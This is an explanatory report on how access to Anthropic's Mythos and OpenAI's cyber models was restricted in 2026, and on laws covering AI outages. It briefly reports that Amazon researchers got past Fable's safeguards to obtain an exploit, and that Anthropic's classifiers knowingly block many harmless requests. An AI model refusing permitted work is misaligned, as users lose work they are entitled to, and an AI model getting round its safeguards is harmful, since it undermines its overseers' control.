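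Anthropic was short of capacity overall, since it was still rationing subscribers' usage at peak hours. But it could have given Mythos priority over those subscribers, so the officials' worry about the company and Anthropic's reply about Mythos could both be true.

Even if the shortage was real, keeping 70 organisations out was a crude way to handle it. Anthropic could have reserved machines for the NSA, put government requests first in the queue or capped each new member's tokens per minute. Any of these would have protected the government's use while still letting a water company scan its software.

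The security objection is harder to answer this way. If each organisation had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a given month, the chance that at least one would do so that month would be about 40% with 50 members, 70% with 120 and 87% with 200. But these figures assume that all members are equally careful, and Anthropic could lower the risk by requiring better security from each.

### June: four times as many members, then a shutdown

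On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as officials had reportedly opposed admitting. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it did so after several weeks of work with the government, existing partners and others. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where an attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

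Neither side explained what had changed. Anthropic had gained SpaceX's data centre in May, and each newcomer had to meet security requirements before getting access, which partly answered both objections. The government was slow to use the model it had reportedly wanted to protect for itself. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, that technology leaders at federal agencies still had no clear direction on how to get or use Mythos.

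By then Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too.

Three days later, on 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

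According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

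The bypass was a problem with Fable's safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and relied on selecting who could use it, but the order cut off those users too. They regained access in stages, and the terms changed again in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the newest Mythos model |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | About 200 organisations, once the newcomers passed security checks |
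| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 June | More than 100 American institutions |
| 21 August | Also Claude Enterprise customers, through a scanning tool |
| 6 October | Anyone who passes one of three levels of checks |

The figure for 26 June comes from *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). In the letter allowing the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). When the government lifted the export controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with it to restore access to Mythos for other partners, including foreign ones.

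The August change let many more organisations benefit from Mythos without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer selects code it owns, Mythos scans it in the background, and the customer receives a list of flaws and suggested fixes. The customer cannot request an attack. This capability restriction is built into the product around the model. It suits companies that only want to repair their own software, but not testers, who may need to carry out an attack to learn whether a defence works.

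### Who can use Mythos in December

The current model, Mythos 5.2, is again the same underlying model as its public counterpart, Fable 5.2. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the April price for Mythos Preview. On a test of scientific work in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two score 75.3% and 74.6%. They differ in how they handle questions about hacking or biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that many of these go to older Opus models instead.

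Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access for security work. Life scientists apply through a separate programme, and passing the cyber checks does not relax the safeguards on biology.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
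| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, now longer | None |

An individual shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and confirms that it has certain login protections. Red Team applicants must also run background checks on staff, use devices they control and prove that they do red-team work. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, the tier Glasswing members are moving to.

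At every tier, Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data, among other things. It also keeps data from those it admits so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

Anthropic now limits the number of people with access, and only for the most dangerous work, whereas in April it limited the number of organisations. If a company using the API exceeds its cap of 25 or 75, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. A cap on people addresses the April leak better than a cap on organisations, because it reduces the number of accounts that someone could borrow or steal.

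### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to applicants from the start of the GPT-5.5 generation, while Anthropic was still choosing Glasswing's members. The programme had three levels. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got fewer refusals when they reviewed code, analysed malware or checked patches. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was the most permissive and came with stronger checks, according to OpenAI. The Decoder reported in May that, for the time being, only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could get it.

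OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, according to SecurityBrief UK, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. It still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. As with Fable and Mythos, the two models had similar abilities, and the user's status mainly determined how much of that ability the company would release.

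Individuals and organisations can both apply, and approval is not automatic. OpenAI asks about the applicant's defensive work and identity. It allows only internal use and tells organisations not to run products for customers from the same workspace. Anthropic also allows only internal use by default, but a security firm can get separate approval to use the model for clients, as long as the clients never prompt it themselves.

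The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which favours large defenders over someone protecting one small company. Approved users of its Codex app turn on reduced refusals with a switch. This is a sensible precaution, since a stolen account or an agent that makes a mistake does less harm if the safeguards are on by default.

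### Did defenders gain time?

Anthropic's main argument for limiting access to a small group was that defenders could repair software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's second post titled *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that the partners had so far found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repair was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects, and Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and agreed that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Another 827 were waiting to be reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

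These figures cover only the first weeks and may miss some patches, but they suggest that the head start most helped organisations that could repair their own code, such as Mozilla. The number of members therefore matters less than what they maintain. Giving 70 more organisations a tool to find flaws in the same volunteer projects would mainly have added to the volunteers' backlog, while giving it to 70 with their own code and programmers would have got more flaws repaired.

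OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's abilities by 5 May, four weeks after Mythos launched, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). OpenAI also kept safeguards on its public version, so attackers did not gain an equal tool. The greater danger is a model of this class without safeguards. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, a period that has only just begun, and that they might release them without safeguards.

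Anthropic's own cheaper models have caught up with Mythos too. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on a test of simulated cyberattacks, ahead of the 61.7% of Mythos 5.1, which was still restricted to vetted users this autumn. The public can buy Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on. Restricting access to Mythos therefore protects less each time a new model comes out, and protection depends more on the safeguards of publicly available models.

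### Who gets to choose

The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's richest technology companies. Two partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their competitors without Mythos could not offer customers the same scans. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

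The choice is defensible because a flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than one in a small company's product, so starting with the largest suppliers protects the most people quickly. This justified giving those suppliers a head start on repairs, but not a lasting advantage in selling security. Defense Access, with its two-day target, has since removed much of that advantage. A new firm that tests other companies' defences is still worse off because, without a recognised accreditation or similar proof, it must have been registered for a year and employ at least two certified testers.

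Amazon's part in the June shutdown raised a different concern about powerful partners, because one company's report led to the withdrawal of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings to the White House, according to PBS. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and a major supplier of computers to Anthropic, and it sells AI models too. A responsible partner should report weaknesses, and there is no sign that Jassy acted to harm a competitor.

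The government's role also grew without clear rules. In April, officials objected in private. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July two unnamed people told CNBC that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now needed government approval, while the White House called participation voluntary. OpenAI had already agreed to limit access to GPT-5.6 at first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to give the model only to vetted partners.

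Officials have a legitimate interest in these lists, since they may know of threats that a company cannot see. But an organisation that they turn away would struggle to appeal without knowing the criteria, and DW reported that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations for Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly shared the concern about government choosing who gets the best models. Anthropic argued in June that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

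Anthropic's current rules are public, and an applicant it refuses may reapply after seven days. But the company can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. As of December, it decides access to the lower two tiers itself and shares the review of the highest with the US government. A foreign power company that wants to test its own grid at the highest tier must therefore go through a review involving the US government.

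## What laws and regulators ask of AI services that fail

Governments helped decide who could use Claude Mythos in 2026, but they ask much less of AI companies when an ordinary service stops working. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, so customers who kept one as a backup for another could not count on it. No AI law clearly required any of the three companies to explain its outage to a regulator.

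### Three services down in one morning

All times below are Pacific, and most come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Service | Start | End | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:07 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
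| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | A routing error, fixed at 8:17, followed by more errors |

Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculates that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all affected at the same time for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's incident to the end of Anthropic's. The overlap is 34 minutes if counted only up to OpenAI's first fix.

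Either figure is far more than chance would produce. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT was up 99.64% of the time over 90 days and claude.ai 99.4%. If they failed independently, both would be down together for:

0.0036 × 0.006 × 129,600 minutes ≈ 2.8 minutes in 90 days

That amounts to a one-hour overlap about every five years. But outages tend to cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers make changes, so some overlap would occur even if the companies shared nothing.

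The Claude and Grok failures probably shared a cause. Their errors began seven minutes apart, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage. Anthropic is a compute partner that rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). However, Anthropic did not say where its own fault was.

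The link to ChatGPT's outage is weaker. Some people on X suggested that users had left Claude and Grok for ChatGPT and overloaded it, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. OpenAI's routing error is a different explanation, though extra traffic could have made such an error worse. Nobody has established a common cause, and ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud outage that day, which counts against early suggestions that a cloud provider caused all three failures.

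### How failures spread between providers

Concentration risk is the danger that one failure will affect many customers because they depend on the same few suppliers. If a company uses Claude and keeps Grok as a backup, both services may depend on the same site in Memphis. Customers can rarely check for such shared dependencies. For example, OpenAI did not name the infrastructure provider whose maintenance error disrupted its services in July. Charlie Dai, a Forrester analyst, told ITPro that companies cannot judge how likely such a failure is to recur when providers don't explain it.

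Customers can also spread a failure themselves by moving together to whatever still works. Suppose three services of equal size each run at 80% of capacity and two of them fail. If one in eight of their users moves to the third, its load becomes:

80% + (2 × 80%) / 8 = 100%

If more than one in eight move, the third service is overloaded too, and retries could keep it overloaded after the others have recovered. This can happen even if the three companies have no supplier in common.

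Ticong advises companies to test their backup by switching off their main model for a while and checking that staff can finish the same task on another model without asking for new access or rebuilding their prompts.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, the main law on AI in Europe, applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which their makers may achieve partly through backups and fail-safe plans. The systems must also withstand outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their "use, outputs or performance".

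An exhaustion attack arguably alters a system's performance, since it can stop the system from answering. But the article's list of AI-specific attacks covers poisoned training data, deceptive inputs and breaches of confidentiality, and does not mention denial of service.

Article 15 applies to the provider of the high-risk system. A general chatbot doesn't usually count as high-risk, so the duty would typically fall on a company that builds a recruitment tool on Claude, not on Anthropic. That company might need a backup, such as a second model or a way for staff to sort applications by hand. The article sets no minimum uptime and doesn't require anyone to report an outage.

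These duties are also not yet in force. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed their start from 2 August 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as machinery have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the trade body for European leasing companies.

The Omnibus also gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act, sole authority over most systems built by the developer of the underlying model. If such a system is high-risk, its maker must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can enter business premises in the EU and copy records, according to the European Union's amending text. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the office could investigate it directly.

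### When an outage counts as a serious incident

Since August 2025, the Act has separately required makers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

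A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Under the code, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. They have up to 15 days to report other incidents. Reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

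Customers lacked these explanations after 3 September, but an outage alone rarely triggers the duty. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An outage would count if a hospital relied on Claude and a patient died because it failed, but probably not if a million people could not work for three hours.

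How an incident is classified can also depend on its cause. An outage caused by a large attack might count as a cybersecurity breach, while an equally long one caused by a faulty update would not. OpenAI's 2023 leak of conversation titles and payment details disrupted far fewer people than many outages, but it would have been more likely to count as a serious incident because it exposed personal data.

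Broader definitions also cause problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and uses AI to classify them. Its entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* covers a failure in July 2026 that drew over 2,000 user reports and lasted less than an hour. The monitor classes the outage as an incident, even though its AI-generated explanation is that disrupting critical infrastructure makes an event an incident and that Claude is not critical infrastructure. The page carries a notice that this should not be treated as the OECD's official view. If every short outage counted, Claude's outages alone would fill much of such a database and make the serious cases harder to find.

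### Financial rules and AI suppliers

Financial regulators deal with outages more directly, because customers need to reach their money whatever the cause of a fault. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to plan for failures, test their systems, report major incidents and consider whether they depend too heavily on one technology supplier.

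An AI outage can count as a major incident under DORA. Suppose a bank uses Claude for a critical function, such as detecting fraudulent payments. More than two hours of downtime passes one of the thresholds, and Claude was down for 2 hours and 53 minutes on 3 September. If the outage also affected more than a tenth of the bank's customers for that service, the bank would have to notify its supervisor within 24 hours of learning of it. Anthropic would have no such duty, and the bank would have to explain a failure it could not inspect or repair itself.

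DORA partly fills this gap by letting European supervisors oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. They can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information, they can fine it up to 1% of its daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. They designated the first 19 suppliers in November 2025, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control this gives regulators over American cloud providers.

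The British regime is similar. The Treasury designates critical third parties, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them jointly. Each designated company must test its critical services, decide how much disruption to them is tolerable and report serious disruptions, so the regime clearly covers outages. The first four were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. In November 2026, the Treasury added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

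Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to be on either list. Google, which makes Gemini, is on both, but as a cloud provider. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud may therefore have a supplier under direct oversight, while one that buys the same model from Anthropic does not.

Dedicated AI developers may soon come under direct supervision in the EU. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that this was likely, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) attributes this to banks' growing dependence on these companies.

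### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers death or injury caused by stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An outage alone does not qualify, so overload would matter under the law only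 if it contributed to one of these incidents, for instance by disabling the software that monitors a dangerous model.

The law's threshold may also be too high to cover some of today's best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The law still binds Anthropic if even one of its models exceeded the threshold, but the requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to models below it.

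### Can a regulator stop a service from growing?

None of these laws limits how many users an AI service may have or how quickly it may add them. A larger service can face more duties, though, because the AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

The EU's rules on dangerous models come closest to such a limit. Its code of practice suggests releasing a model in stages, for example to vetted users first, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious systemic risk. A shortage of servers would not normally justify such an order. In the United States, the White House reportedly objected to giving 70 more organisations access to Mythos over concerns about user numbers and computing power, but it cited no published rule.

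Banking offers a clearer precedent. In April 2024, the Reserve Bank of India barred Kotak Mahindra Bank from taking on new customers online and from issuing new credit cards. Kotak had suffered frequent outages, and the regulator found that the bank had not built computer systems to match its growth. Existing customers kept their services. The regulator lifted the ban in February 2025, after the bank made improvements.

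An AI regulator with the same power could have told a company in Anthropic's position in spring 2026 to stop selling new subscriptions until it had enough machines. Such an order would have protected the subscribers whose limits Anthropic tightened, but it would not have prevented the faulty updates behind many outages. Demand could also have kept rising without new customers, because existing users can run more agents.

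### Proposals to limit deployment

*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, proposes that AI companies prepare in advance a set of limits to use if a model turns out to be dangerous after release. A company can block certain users or admit only approved ones, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid particular uses or shut the model down. These options let it match its response to the danger instead of choosing between doing nothing and cutting everyone off.

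In June 2026, Anthropic had no way to exclude only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep control over access to their models and agree with customers beforehand that the developer may restrict it, which lets customers prepare a backup. Their framework does not work for models whose weights are public, because the developer cannot take them back.

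The same tools help against overload, although O'Brien and colleagues designed them for catastrophic risks. How long a limit should last depends on the reason for it. A company can lift a capacity limit when new machines arrive, but new machines are no reason to lift a limit on a dangerous model, because they make the model more dangerous.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes extending the response to several companies. If a model failed tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) focuses on finding out where and how people use models after release. A regulator would need this information to limit growth sensibly, because ten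 million people asking for recipes create less risk than a hundred power companies relying on one model.

### A limit on ability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limit would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each level.

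Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower perplexity is better: a model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5.

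Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work together, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected the perplexity limit to lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A model can get much better at programming this way without getting better at predicting ordinary text. It may also learn to reason for longer, which takes more GPU time per answer, so the limit could add to the load on AI services.

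Altman and Brockman want to keep AI under human control. Their proposal would do little about outages, whatever measure they chose, because a model below the limit could still have a billion users and too few servers. Mythos, by contrast, caused alarm in April because of its abilities, although only about 50 organisations could officially use it.

### Should the law require AI services to stay up?

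One argument for regulating availability is that customers cannot compare providers well. Anthropic leaves overload refusals off its status page, and OpenAI's overall figure seems to count ChatGPT as down when any part of it fails. A shared definition of downtime would cost the companies little. Another argument is that a provider doesn't bear all the harm from its failures, because its customers may switch to a rival and overload it. In finance, suppliers caused a third of the technology failures reported under DORA, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

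The main argument against a minimum uptime is the cost of idle machines. In the example of three equal services, suppose a law required each to keep room for a third of the other two services' users. Each could then normally run at no more than 60% of capacity instead of 80%, so it would need a third more machines for the same work. Customers would face higher prices or lower usage limits, although many of them can easily wait a few hours. The rule would also favour the largest companies, which can best afford spare GPUs.

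A strict uptime rule could also make services less safe. A company facing a fine for downtime might hesitate to shut off a dangerous model, or might let requests through when its safety checks fail. It could switch to a weaker model at busy times, which would keep its uptime high but make its answers worse.

The case for disclosure of outages is much stronger than the case for a general minimum level of service. Large AI providers could report long outages to a regulator in confidence, including the cause and the suppliers involved, so that someone outside the companies would know when several services depend on the same site. A minimum level of service makes sense for uses where people could come to serious harm, such as emergency care, and a hospital or bank can often identify those uses better than the AI company can. The minimum should exempt shutdowns made for safety if the company explains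 them afterwards.
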